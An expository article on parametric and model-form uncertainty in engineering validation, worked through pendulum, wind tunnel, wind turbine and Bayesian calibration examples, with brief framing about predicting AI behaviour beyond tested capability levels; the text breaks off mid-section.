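# Parametric and Model-Form Uncertainty in Engineering Validation, and in Claims About Untested AI Capability

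## Uncertain inputs, wrong equations and the range of tested conditions

Engineers use calculations to predict how a structure, vehicle or machine will behave in conditions where nobody has yet observed it. Such a prediction can be wrong because the inputs are inaccurate, for instance when nobody has measured a material's strength accurately. This is called *parametric uncertainty*. Even with accurate inputs, the equations may be wrong or leave out something that matters, which is called *model-form uncertainty*. Measuring the inputs better reduces parametric uncertainty but does little for model-form uncertainty, which can stay too small to notice in every test and then dominate in untested conditions. The same problem now arises with AI systems, since developers and governments want to know how a system will behave at a level of ability that nobody has yet evaluated.

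The vocabulary comes from professional guides. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published one for fluid-dynamics simulations in 1998, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one for solid mechanics in 2006. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) surveyed the mathematics behind the practice and took its definition of validation from the 1998 guide. The council was part of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

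In engineering, a "model" is the set of equations, simulation or fitted curve that makes a prediction, while in AI it is the trained network whose behaviour people want to predict. Here, *predictive model* always means the equations, simulation or curve, and *AI system* means the trained network together with its tools. If a laboratory fits a line to the test scores of several small networks and uses it to predict the score of a larger one, the line is the predictive model and the networks are AI systems.

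### Three sources of error

Engineers call the output on which a decision depends the *quantity of interest*. They need to specify it because a model may predict the average stress in a beam well but the maximum stress badly.

Three activities deal with the errors in that output. *Verification* checks how accurately a computer program solves the equations of the predictive model. *Validation* compares the results with measurements to judge whether the predictive model is good enough for a stated use. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far the true value may lie from the computed one and, ideally, how much each source of uncertainty contributes.

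The council's report illustrates the sources of uncertainty with an aluminium rod that strikes an aluminium plate at high speed, where the quantity of interest is how deep the rod goes. The uncertain inputs include the rod's size and speed and the thermodynamic properties of the metal. The equations have no exact solution for such a case, so a computer solves them approximately on a finite grid, which introduces numerical error. The form of the equations is another source of uncertainty. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy is hardly in doubt, but the analyst also assumes that metal under such pressure flows like a fluid, and so neglects its strength. Such an assumption usually holds over a much narrower range than the conservation laws do, and the narrowest assumption limits the range of the whole prediction.

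Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, use the same three headings: inputs, numerical approximation and model form. Virginia Tech's web page *Uncertainty Quantification* gives a remedy for each. Analysts propagate input uncertainty by running the predictive model many times with different plausible inputs to see how far the output moves. Verification addresses numerical error, and validation addresses model form. The National Research Council found that analysts had concentrated on propagating input uncertainty, and it described methods for model-form error as "in their infancy" by comparison.

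### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can also be divided into aleatory and epistemic. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from real variation, such as the scatter in length among parts from one production line. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more knowledge can reduce it. The uncertainty in an input can be either kind or both, so this division doesn't match the one between parametric and model-form uncertainty. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a factory that makes parts nominally 0.5 metres long. The length of any part from the line is a random quantity, which enough measurements will describe, so its uncertainty is aleatory. The length of one specific part is a fixed number, so if it is unknown, the uncertainty is epistemic. If the factory has measured only three parts, the uncertainty is a mixture, because the shape of the random variation is poorly known.

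They treat model-form uncertainty as epistemic throughout and express it as an interval around the prediction, with no probabilities attached to the values inside. The category is somewhat broader than its name suggests. After propagating the known input uncertainties, they assign any remaining disagreement with experiment to model form, though they admit that part of it may come from poor knowledge of the inputs. Classifying a real failure as parametric or model-form therefore takes evidence beyond the size of the error.

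A weapons stockpile example in the National Academies report shows why the difference matters to a decision. In the first version, a manufacturing process leaves 10% of weapons defective at random. In the second, nobody can test the weapons, and experts see a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong, in which case none of the weapons works. A single weapon has a 10% chance of failing in both versions, but the chance that two weapons both fail is 1% in the first and 10% in the second. Holding more weapons therefore protects against random manufacturing defects but not against an error in the science, which would affect them all.

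### A pendulum

A pendulum is simple enough to show parametric and model-form error side by side. The textbook formula for its period, the time of one full swing out and back, is

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The period grows with the square root of the length, so a 1% error in L gives an error of about 0.5% in the period. For a pendulum one metre long, a mistake of a centimetre shifts a period of two seconds by a hundredth of a second. A better tape measure cures that.

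The formula also contains an approximation. Newton's laws give the motion as

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical, and the textbook derivation replaces sin θ by θ, which is nearly right when the angle is small. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, set out what the replacement costs. If the bob starts from rest at an angle θ₀, the amplitude, the exact period is

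T = T₀ × (2/π) K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2)

where K is a standard integral that a computer has to evaluate numerically. A first approximation, which Bernoulli found in 1749, is T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), with the angle in radians. The table gives the exact excess over T₀, and the value of g that an experimenter would work out by timing a swing and trusting the textbook formula.

| Amplitude | Exact period exceeds T₀ by | Inferred g (true value 9.81 m/s²) |
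|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.2% | 9.77 |
| 20° | 0.8% | 9.66 |
| 45° | 4.0% | 9.07 |
| 90° | 18% | 7.04 |

For swings below about 16 degrees, the one-centimetre error in length matters more than the neglected effect of amplitude. At 90 degrees, the neglected effect is 36 times as large as the effect of the length error. Measuring the length more precisely doesn't reveal the neglected effect, although it makes a mismatch harder to attribute to an error in length. Timing the pendulum at a large amplitude, or very carefully at two different amplitudes, does reveal it. The *discrepancy* is the difference between reality and the predictive model run at its best input values. Here, it is the gap that remains when L and g have their true values.

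The last column of the table shows how calibration can hide a discrepancy. *Calibration* means adjusting the coefficients of a predictive model until it fits observations. An experimenter who does not know g and calibrates it on swings of 20 degrees gets 9.66 and a perfect fit, because the wrong value of g compensates for the error in the equation. The calibrated formula then gives periods that are 0.8% too long for small swings and almost 15% too short at 90 degrees. Aggarwal, Verma and Arun (2005), in *Simple Pendulum Revisited*, point out that the error in g stays below 10% for swings under 45 degrees, which may be good enough for a classroom. They also cite an experiment that reached an accuracy of one part in ten thousand, but only by including eight or nine correction terms. When the form of a predictive model is inadequate, the National Research Council advises treating the fitted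 values as tuning parameters rather than as estimates of the actual physical constants.

Once somebody suspects that amplitude matters, they can write T = T₀(1 + cθ₀²) and estimate c from timings, which turns a model-form uncertainty into a parametric one that is easier to handle. This works only for effects that someone has thought of, and the new formula still has a limited range. Even with the correct value, c = 1/16, it errs by more than 0.5% beyond 60 degrees. The "exact" period is also incomplete. Earlier stopwatch measurements were systematically longer than the calculated period above 35 degrees, which Lima and Arun attributed to air resistance. Their own measurements, made with a heavy lead cylinder on a sewing thread and timed with a laser, were closer to the calculated curve.

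People do not readily suspect that an equation is wrong. Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*, compared two groups of about 130 physics students each. One group practised comparing data with predictions and acting on the result. Early in the course, the students timed pendulums at 10 and 20 degrees. The two periods differ by about 0.6%, or a hundredth of a second per swing, which a stopwatch can detect over many swings. Few students in either group questioned the pendulum formula, and many in the practice group said they wanted better data to improve the agreement. By week 17, in another experiment where the equation was inadequate, over three-quarters of the practice group noticed the disagreement, nearly four times the share in the other group. These students were beginners working from a textbook, so the result is limited evidence about professional engineers,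 but it suggests that people need training to develop the habit of doubting the equation.

### Inside and outside the tested range

The *validation domain* is the set of conditions under which people have compared the model's predictions with measurements. The *application domain* is the set of conditions for which they want predictions. Suppose a clockmaker tests the textbook pendulum formula on pendulums between half a metre and one and a half metres long, with swings of up to 7 degrees. The formula's error in that range stays below 0.1%, about the usual error of a stopwatch measurement. A prediction for a one-metre pendulum at 5 degrees is an *interpolation*, because it is within the tested conditions. A prediction for a swing of 90 degrees is an *extrapolation*, and it is 15% below the true period (the 18% in the table is the same gap as a share of the formula's value).

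Agreement with tests inside the tested range is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a formula outside it. A formula that failed at 5 degrees would deserve little trust at 90, but the tests cannot distinguish between models whose predictions coincide in the tested range. The textbook formula and the exact one both pass every test up to 7 degrees, so the clockmaker cannot use those results to decide which one to use at 90.

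A computed error band can leave out errors in the equation itself. The National Academies report describes a hypothetical experiment that drops a bowling ball from heights of 10 to 50 metres, uses the times to narrow down g, and then checks the prediction at 60 metres, where it agrees well. The same calculation then predicts the drop time from 100 metres, with an error band that covers measurement error and the remaining uncertainty about g, but not air resistance, which the equation omits. The omission hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds, but the same equation fails for a basketball and a baseball.

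One response is to extrapolate the error as well. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, fit a trend to the errors they find inside the tested range, extend it to the untested conditions and add a margin for scatter. This is better than assuming that the error stays constant, but it still assumes that the error keeps following the same trend. A straight line through the pendulum's errors up to 10 degrees would suggest an error of around 2% at 90 degrees, but the actual error is 18%.

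It can also be hard to say where the tested range ends. Engineering problems often have dozens of inputs, and the National Academies report notes that with so many, virtually any new case lies outside the region that a finite set of tests encloses. The pendulum presents a subtler difficulty, because the textbook formula leaves out amplitude. A clockmaker who described the tests by the formula's inputs would list lengths from half a metre to one and a half metres, and would wrongly conclude that a one-metre pendulum swinging through 90 degrees lies well inside the tested range. For this reason, the National Research Council wants a description of the conditions to include those that the model does not account for. It also rejects the bare claim that a model is "validated" and wants the claim to name the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the conditions for which it holds.

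For AI systems, the most important boundary is often the *tested capability level*, the highest level of ability at which anyone has evaluated them for the behaviour in question. A more capable successor may also differ from the tested systems in other ways, including some that the predictive model has no term for.

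## A wind tunnel calculation and a blind test of wind turbine codes

Engineers can put parametric uncertainty, model-form uncertainty and numerical error into a single prediction and compare their sizes. Roy and Oberkampf did this for a hypersonic wind tunnel, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. They made up the experimental data, so the calculation illustrates the method but can't test its accuracy. A comparison of wind turbine codes in 2000 used real measurements. Every participant received the same inputs, and none had seen the measurements.

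### The temperature in the tunnel

A hypersonic wind tunnel releases hot, compressed air through a narrow throat into a widening nozzle, where the air expands, speeds up and cools. In the example, the air starts at about 1,200 K and reaches the test section at 85 K and roughly eight times the speed of sound. Below 80 K, the air can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage the object under test. The quantity of interest is therefore the temperature at the start of the test section. The engineers want 95% confidence that this temperature will be at least 80 K when the tunnel runs at 20 megapascals (MPa), about 200 times atmospheric pressure.

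The predictive model is a one-dimensional form of the Euler equations, which conserve mass, momentum and energy but leave out friction in the air. A single run with the nominal inputs gives 85.3 K, which is 5.3 K above the limit.

Two of the inputs are uncertain. The stagnation temperature, which is the temperature of the air before it expands, varies randomly from run to run, so its uncertainty is aleatory. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K. The other input is the effective radius of the test section. A layer of slow air along the wall narrows the channel left for the fast flow. This layer is thinner when its flow is smooth, or *laminar*, than when it is turbulent. Separate calculations gave an effective radius of 0.14 metres for a fully laminar layer and 0.13 metres for a fully turbulent one. Nobody knows how turbulent the layer is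 at 20 MPa, so Roy and Oberkampf treat the radius as an epistemic uncertainty. They allow any value from 0.13 to 0.14 metres and regard none as more likely than another.

### Nested sampling and the probability box

*Nested sampling* keeps the two kinds of input uncertainty separate. An outer loop picks a radius from the interval, and an inner loop runs the predictive model at that radius with each of 100 randomly drawn stagnation temperatures. The 100 results form a cumulative curve, which shows the share of runs that ended at or below any given temperature. The process then repeats with another radius. Roy and Oberkampf used ten radii, for 1,000 runs in all.

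This produces ten curves side by side, and the region between the outermost ones is a *probability box*, or p-box. The slope of its edges reflects the run-to-run variation, and its width reflects ignorance of the radius. For any temperature, the box gives a range of probabilities instead of a single probability.

A narrower effective channel expands the air less and leaves it roughly 5 K warmer, so the cold edge of the box corresponds to a radius of 0.14 metres. The temperature in the test section is proportional to the stagnation temperature, so a standard deviation of 40 K in the stagnation temperature becomes about 2.8 K in the test section. At the cold edge, the 80 K limit lies 1.9 standard deviations below the nominal 85.3 K, and the chance of falling below it is about 3%. At the warm edge, that chance is practically zero. The tunnel therefore meets the requirement on input uncertainty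 alone.

An analyst could avoid the outer loop by treating every radius in the interval as equally likely, but this assumes a distribution that nobody has observed. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, calculated the effect in a similar problem, where the exit radius of a nozzle lay between 0.016 and 0.02 metres. When they treated the radius as an interval, engineers could count on a thrust of 2,648 newtons with 95% confidence. Assuming a uniform distribution over the same interval raised the figure to 2,689 newtons without any new information about the nozzle.

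### The area validation metric

To estimate the model-form uncertainty, Roy and Oberkampf suppose that engineers ran experiments at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. At these pressures the layer along the wall is certain to be laminar, so the radius is fixed at 0.14 metres and only the stagnation temperature varies. Roy and Oberkampf generated the measurements by adding a bias and random measurement error to the predictive model's own results. At 10 MPa, the ten synthetic measurements range from 78.5 to 86.4 K and average 82.4 K, nearly 3 K colder than the nominal prediction.

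The *area validation metric* reduces the mismatch to one number. The analyst plots the cumulative curve of the predictions and the cumulative curve of the measurements, which rises by a tenth at each of the ten values, and computes the area between them:

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

Here F(x) is the predicted share of results at or below temperature x, and S(x) is the measured share. F and S have no units, so the area d is in kelvin. If the measurements have the same distribution as the predictions but lie 3 K lower, d is 3 K. In the three experiments, d is 3.1 K at 7 MPa, 2.89 K at 10 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa.

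The metric works with very few measurements and requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it discards information. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the prediction was too warm or too cold. It also doesn't distinguish a wrong average from a wrong amount of scatter. Two bell curves with the same average and standard deviations 3.6 K apart would give the same area of 2.9 K. *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) criticises the metric because its result depends on the shapes of the two distributions. Roy and Oberkampf themselves point out that random measurement error increases the area and so is wrongly counted against the predictive model.

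Poorly measured inputs have the opposite effect. If the experimenters don't know an input well, the prediction for their experiment is itself a p-box, and the metric counts only the mismatch outside the box. Roy and Oberkampf consider this leeway appropriate, since the experiment then provides less evidence against the equations. But ignorance of the inputs can also hide an error in the equations. If nobody had known the radius during the experiments, and the air had come out 3 K warmer than the laminar prediction instead of colder, the measurements would have fallen inside the box and the metric would have been close to zero. Validation experiments therefore need carefully measured inputs.

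### Extrapolating to 20 MPa

Roy and Oberkampf have no data at 20 MPa, so they fit a straight line to the three values of the metric:

d = 3.518 − 0.0608p

where p is the pressure in MPa. At 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K. They then calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the metric from one further experiment should fall if the trend really is a straight line. The interval is 2.30 ± 0.97 K. They take its upper end, 3.27 K, and move both edges of the p-box outwards by that amount.

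They add numerical error last. The computer divides the nozzle into cells, and grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells give 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. Extrapolating to an infinitely fine grid gives 86.00 K, so the result from the 128-cell grid, which they used for all 1,000 runs, is about 0.69 K too low. They multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25 and widen the box again, by 0.86 K on each side.

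The table shows how each step changes the probability at the cold edge of the box, calculated directly from the normal distribution.

| Sources of uncertainty included | Highest chance of falling below 80 K |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 3% |
| Inputs and model form | 24% |
| Inputs, model form and numerical error | 34% |

Roy and Oberkampf's own full calculation gives a chance of up to 25%. They used only 100 random temperatures for each radius, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the chance is far above the 5% the requirement allows. They conclude that the engineers should raise the stagnation temperature, and the same arithmetic suggests an increase of about 50 K.

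Variation in the stagnation temperature, an uncertain input, adds the most width to the result, about ±5.6 K at the 95% level, compared with ±3.27 K for model form. But the calculation passes when only input uncertainty is counted, and adding the model-form allowance is enough to make it fail. Roy and Balch's nozzle, which has to deliver 2,600 newtons with 95% confidence, also passes on input uncertainty alone, with 2,648 newtons. Subtracting 45 newtons for model form leaves it just above the requirement. Subtracting another 37 for numerical error reduces the figure to 2,566 and raises the chance of missing the target to 22%.

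Roy and Oberkampf add that, in limited testing of their approach, model-form uncertainty has been "a dominant contributor" to the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate predictive models. They give no count of these tests, so the remark is better read as a report of experience than as a statistical finding.

### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

The fitted line slopes downwards, so the estimated discrepancy shrinks as the pressure rises beyond the tested range. It reaches zero near 58 MPa, which implies that the model is perfect there, but nothing in the physics of the example supports that. The prediction interval is supposed to compensate by widening with distance from the data, but it widens slowly. Together, the line and interval give an allowance of 3.52 K at 7 MPa, 3.27 K at 10 MPa, 3.20 K at 12 MPa and 3.27 K at 20 MPa. The allowance at 20 MPa, well outside the tested range,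 is therefore the same as at 10 MPa, in the middle of it. The direction of the slope depends on a handful of data points. In the thrust example the line slopes upwards, and the allowance grows from about 32 newtons at the highest tested pressure to 45 at the pressure of interest.

Fitting a line to three points in effect uses up two of them and leaves only one *degree of freedom* for estimating how far the data scatter around the line. The points happen to lie within 0.02 K of the line, but the interval is as wide as 0.97 K, mainly because statisticians multiply the estimated scatter by 12.71 when there is one degree of freedom. The multiplier drops to 3.18 with the five experiments of the thrust example and to about 2 with many experiments.

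The interval also depends on the assumption that the error follows a straight line. Roy and Oberkampf chose the line to illustrate the method and say that other curves could be used. A parabola passes exactly through the same three points and gives 2.84 K at 20 MPa, which is still inside the interval. But it turns upwards beyond about 15 MPa and reaches almost 12 K at 58 MPa, where the line gives zero with an interval of ±4.2 K. The choice of trend for the error is therefore a separate model-form uncertainty, which cannot be resolved with the three experiments alone.

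Turbulence is a more serious gap, because all three experiments had a laminar layer along the wall. If the layer turns turbulent at 20 MPa, the prediction is for a kind of flow in which nobody has compared the model with measurements. Roy and Balch concede that the extrapolation does not cover cases where different physics operates at the new conditions, and they suggest asking experts to adjust the estimate. In the tunnel example, turbulence enters only through the interval for the radius, an uncertain input. This is adequate only if a turbulent layer does nothing except narrow the channel and the separate calculation of that narrowing is correct.

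An analyst who built the wall layer into the main equations would classify an error in its turbulent behaviour as model-form error. Roy and Oberkampf treat the same ignorance as uncertainty in the inputs. The choice doesn't affect their conclusion, because turbulence warms the air and the cold edge of the box comes from the laminar case. It matters more in the thrust example, where the turbulent end of the interval gives the lowest thrust, so an error in the calculated radius of 0.016 metres would directly affect the decision.

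Roy and Oberkampf also say that their framework doesn't address experiments that measured an output other than the quantity of interest, or data that come mostly from distantly related systems. They warn that some model-form uncertainties are hard to identify, such as those from an abnormal environment, damage or misuse. In their view, an analyst can't assess accuracy beyond the tested conditions and can only estimate uncertainty. Earlier work on measuring mismatches, by Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), didn't cover the step from mismatch to predictive capability.

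### Fitting coefficients to the wrong equation

Many analysts calibrate a predictive model to the available data instead and make no separate allowance for its form. Schroeder and Mullins (2016), in *Exploring Model Form Uncertainty Approaches with a Burgers’ Equation Example*, demonstrate the risk with an equation for a moving fluid:

∂u/∂t + c ∂(uᵖ)/∂x = d ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the velocity at position x and time t, c controls how fast a disturbance travels, and d controls how fast it smooths out. They generated data with p = 2, which gives Burgers' equation, and then tried to predict the data with p = 1. The true coefficients were c = 0.8 and d = 0.05. The initial velocity formed a flat-topped bump along x, rising from 0.5 to 1.5 and then falling back.

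When p = 2, each part of the bump travels at a speed of 2cu, apart from the smoothing. The crest therefore moves at 2.4 and the base at 0.8, so the crest gains on the fluid in front of it and the leading side steepens. When p = 1, every part travels at the same speed c, so no value of c can be right for the whole bump. Schroeder and Mullins fitted the wrong equation to velocity records at positions 4 and 6 and got c = 1.41 and d = 0.19. The fitted speed is a compromise between the slow base and the fast crest, and the smoothing coefficient is almost four times its true value. Fitting to records at positions 4 and 8 gave similar values, 1.46 and 0.20. As with the pendulum's fitted g, the fitted coefficients partly compensated for an error in the equation.

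They then considered three kinds of prediction. For the velocity at position 6, between two measured positions, they judged that a correction term fitted to the mismatch should work well. For the velocity at position 8, beyond the measured positions, they advised against such a term unless its form is well known. The third prediction was of a different output, the flux (the rate at which the moving quantity passes a point). A correction carried over from the velocity data captured the trends in the flux but missed an offset that the velocity data did not contain.

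In the same survey, they called Roy and Oberkampf's approach conservative because it keeps the original coefficients and adds the mismatch as uncertainty, but they cautioned that a conservative answer "may still be wrong". Their conclusions are working hypotheses from conference slides about one equation.

Whiting (2019), in *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches*, compared methods by treating a detailed simulation of the flow around a wing section with a flap as the true answer and using a much simpler theory of thin wings as the predictive model. A modified area metric, with an allowance for small samples, generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large. Bayesian calibration of a discrepancy term did best when plentiful data covered the application domain. This supports Roy and Oberkampf's approach for cases like the tunnel, although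 Roy chaired Whiting's thesis committee and the comparison used simulated rather than experimental data.

### The wind turbine blind comparison

Outdoor wind changes speed and direction constantly, so when a code mispredicts a turbine's output, an engineer has trouble telling whether the equations or the assumed wind was wrong. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) avoided this problem by testing a research turbine with a 10-metre rotor at NASA's Ames centre, in a wind tunnel whose test section is 24.4 metres high and 36.6 metres wide. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001) report in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* that the flow speed stayed within 0.25% of its nominal value and that the tunnel walls had a negligible effect. Pressure readings taken a week apart were nearly identical. By May 2000, NREL had data for more than 1,700 test conditions.

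NREL kept the results secret and invited experts to predict some of them. Thirty people from 18 organisations took part, using 19 different modelling tools. The instructions (NREL, 2000) list the wind speed, air density, air temperature, rotor speed, blade angles and direction of the wind relative to the rotor for each of 20 cases. In the first case, the wind blew straight at the rotor at 7.0 metres per second, the air had a density of 1.246 kilograms per cubic metre and the rotor turned 71.9 times a minute. The modellers also received a detailed description of the turbine. They predicted the torque on the shaft, the bending of the blades and the forces at five points along a blade. NREL published the comparison without identifying who had made each prediction.

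The simplest codes divide a blade into strips and look up the lift and drag of each strip in a table. The data in the table usually come from tests on a wing section that does not rotate. Other codes calculate the wake behind the rotor in more detail. The most elaborate, computational fluid dynamics (CFD) codes, solve equations for the airflow on a grid.

The hardest condition for all of them is *stall*. As the wind strengthens while the rotor turns at a constant speed, the air meets the blade at a steeper angle. Above a certain angle, the air separates from the blade's surface, and the forces become unsteady and difficult to calculate. No part of the blade stalled at a wind speed of 7 metres per second, but at 20 metres per second the stalled region extended from the root to 80% of the blade's length. The table gives the range of predictions as a percentage of the measured value, for wind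 blowing straight at the rotor.

| Condition | Predicted power | Predicted blade bending |
|---|---|---|
| No stall | 25% to 175% | 85% to 150% |
| Stall, at higher wind speeds | 30% to 275% | 60% to 125% |

These ranges come from the summary by Simms and colleagues, whose more detailed discussion gives 30% to 250% for power at 20 metres per second. With either range, the highest prediction of power in stall was at least eight times the lowest. The result without stall surprised the participants more, because they considered those conditions easy and the highest prediction was still seven times the lowest. Difficult physics at high wind speeds therefore cannot explain all of the disagreement.

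### What the spread contains

Giving every team the same inputs helps to isolate the effect of model form, because teams that assume different wind speeds will make different predictions even with identical equations. Here, all the teams used the same speed, and the tunnel typically held it to within 0.1 metres per second. The power carried by the wind varies with the cube of its speed, so at 7 metres per second an error of 0.1 changes the power by about 4%. This is far too little to explain a prediction that is a quarter of the measured power. The participants could not easily blame the measurements either, since these often lay near the average of the predictions.

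The spread still includes more than differences between equations, probably including some numerical error. NREL also left important choices to the modellers, because it wanted the comparison to include the effect of the person as well as the code. The turbine description contained results from many wind tunnel tests of the blade's wing section, and each modeller had to decide which to use or how to combine them. Many codes then needed a correction, chosen by the modeller, for the effects of rotation and of airflow along the blade. Participants at the meeting where NREL revealed the results suspected that these choices caused most of the disagreement at 7 metres per second. Simms and colleagues left the task of dividing the spread among its causes to later research.

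According to the list of entries, three organisations used the same aerodynamics package, AeroDyn. Differences among their predictions would have given some idea of how much the modeller affected the results, but readers cannot tell which predictions are theirs because the plots are anonymous. NREL also planned a second phase, in which modellers would receive some of the measurements, calibrate their codes and predict the same cases again. An improvement would have shown how much of the error adjusting the coefficients could remove. It would not have shown that the coefficients had caused the error, as Schroeder and Mullins's example illustrates.

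Total power is also a weak test of the equations. Some codes predicted too much force on one part of the blade and too little on another, and the errors cancelled to give the right total. One code predicted torque well and blade bending badly. Anyone who validated such a code on power alone and then used it to design a blade would get a poor structure.

The clearest evidence for model-form error comes from a CFD code that solved the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations around the blade. These equations include the friction that the Euler equations omit. The code consistently gave the best predictions of the forces along the blade when the wind came straight at the rotor, even in extreme stall. Improving the physics thus removed much of the error that the other codes showed under the same conditions. However, this was only one success among many entries, and the code could handle only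 the simplest cases, each of which took days of computer time. Its user also reported that it had previously given poor results for some other wing sections.

The evidence points to model form as the larger problem, if the term includes the modellers' assumptions about how a rotating blade differs from a fixed wing section. More complete equations would have helped, and so would force measurements on rotating blades, which the experiment supplied for later codes. Better measurements of the tunnel would not have helped. Manufacturers could also change the design to avoid the conditions in which their models were weakest. Some turbines limit their power in strong winds by letting their blades stall, and others by turning their blades to a different angle. One participant said that the European industry was moving away from the stalling designs because their loads were hard to predict.

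### Where parametric uncertainty ends

The wind turbine codes show why the division between the two kinds of uncertainty is not sharp. The lift of a blade strip is a number that the modeller enters, so its uncertainty is parametric. But using that number also assumes that a strip on a rotating blade behaves like a fixed wing section, perhaps with a particular correction. A more precise test of a fixed section would reduce the parametric uncertainty but not the model-form uncertainty in this assumption. The radius in the tunnel example also involves both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers could narrow its interval by measuring where the layer along the wall becomes turbulent, as Roy and Balch recommend for their nozzle, but that measurement would not test whether changing the radius accounts for all the effects of turbulence.

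Whether an uncertainty counts as parametric or model-form therefore depends on how the analyst wrote the equations. Adding an amplitude term to the pendulum formula likewise turned a model-form uncertainty into a parametric one. Anyone who reports a figure for model-form uncertainty should also list the physical effects that the analysis treated as inputs, and say whether anyone has tested them under the conditions of the prediction.

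## A simulated machine with friction left out of its model

The teams in the wind turbine comparison could not separate errors in their coefficients from errors in their equations. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, published in 2001 by the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, presents a method for estimating both from the same measurements, with a separate term for the error in the equations. Analysts usually fitted a model by ad hoc methods and then made predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan's predictions also allow for the uncertainty that remains in those values and try to correct for faults in the model itself. They applied the method to data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Russia, and to a simulated nuclear accident.

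O'Hagan and Jenny Brynjarsdóttir later tried the method on an imaginary machine. They had invented the machine, so they knew exactly what its predictive model left out.

### The equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan write each observation as a sum of three parts:

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the measured value and x stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as the wind speed. The model's prediction is f(x, θ), where θ stands for the coefficients that need calibrating. δ(x) is the discrepancy under conditions x, and ε is measurement noise. The original version also multiplies f by an unknown factor, but most later papers set that factor to one, according to Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration*.

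In the Bayesian method, analysts start with a *prior* distribution, which expresses how plausible they consider each possible value before seeing the data. They then give more weight to the values that make the observed data likely, which gives the *posterior* distribution. This is straightforward for θ, which is usually a handful of numbers, but δ is a whole curve and needs a prior over curves.

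Kennedy and O'Hagan used a *Gaussian process*, which treats the heights of the curve at any set of points as jointly normal. In the simplest version the expected height is zero everywhere. One number sets the typical size of the discrepancy, and another sets how quickly it can change. A common formula for the correlation between the heights at two points x and x′ is

exp(−γ(x − x′)²)

If γ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.88 between points half a unit apart, 0.14 at two units and nearly zero at four. Measurements therefore reduce uncertainty about the discrepancy at nearby points but hardly reduce it at distant ones.

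### Fitting a straight line to a curve

The imaginary machine turns effort, x, into work. Without friction, the work would be 0.65x. Friction takes a growing share, so the true curve flattens:

work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The loss is 5% of the ideal output at an effort of 1, 17% at 4 and 23% at 6. The analyst's predictive model is the straight line θx, which omits friction. The coefficient θ still has a physical meaning. It is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65.

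Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used this example to show that ignoring the discrepancy can make estimates biased and overconfident. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives results for observations spread evenly over efforts from 0.1 to 4. The table shows 95% intervals calculated from his estimates, assuming the spread he reports is a standard deviation. Multiplying each interval by the effort gives a prediction of the work at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, and at 6, outside it.

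| Observations | θ (true value 0.65) | Work at effort 1.5 (true value 0.91) | Work at effort 6 (true value 3.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.76 to 0.93 | 3.03 to 3.71 |
| 31 | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.81 to 0.90 | 3.22 to 3.62 |
| 91 | 0.55 to 0.59 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 3.28 to 3.57 |

No interval for θ contains the true value, and the intervals narrow as observations accumulate. At an effort of 1.5, the interval from 11 observations contains the right answer, but only because it is wide. With unlimited data, the parametric uncertainty disappears and the estimate of θ settles at 0.566. The prediction is then 6% too low at an effort of 1.5 and 13% too high at 6, and all of this error comes from the missing friction.

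The value 0.566 is the slope of the straight line closest to the curve between efforts of 0.1 and 4, so it depends on where the experimenter took the measurements. With unlimited data, O'Hagan's estimate settles at 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, and at 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. An experimenter could reduce the bias by measuring at low effort, where friction matters least, but would need to suspect friction before choosing that design. Reducing the bias to 1% would require keeping every measurement below an effort of about 0.27.

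O'Hagan's second example shows that accurate predictions do not prove that a model's coefficients are accurate. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The model gives the object's temperature at time t as θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), which assumes exponential cooling, but the true cooling follows a different curve. O'Hagan fitted the model to 91 observations from each of three periods.

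| Period of the observations | Initial heating rate θ₁ (true value 10) | Peak temperature (true value 12.17) | Time of the peak (true value 2.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 | 19.42 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 | 14.75 | 3.61 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 | 11.85 | 2.52 |

Only the last period includes the peak. It gives the best prediction of the peak and the worst estimate of the heating rate, which is 28% too high. The early observations give a better heating rate, but extrapolating from them overestimates the peak by 60%.

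### Adding a discrepancy term

When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, the posterior distribution for θ became much wider. More observations no longer made the analyst more confident in a wrong value, but the distribution still missed the true value of 0.65.

The cause is that every value of θ fits perfectly if the discrepancy makes up the difference. The table shows this for three values.

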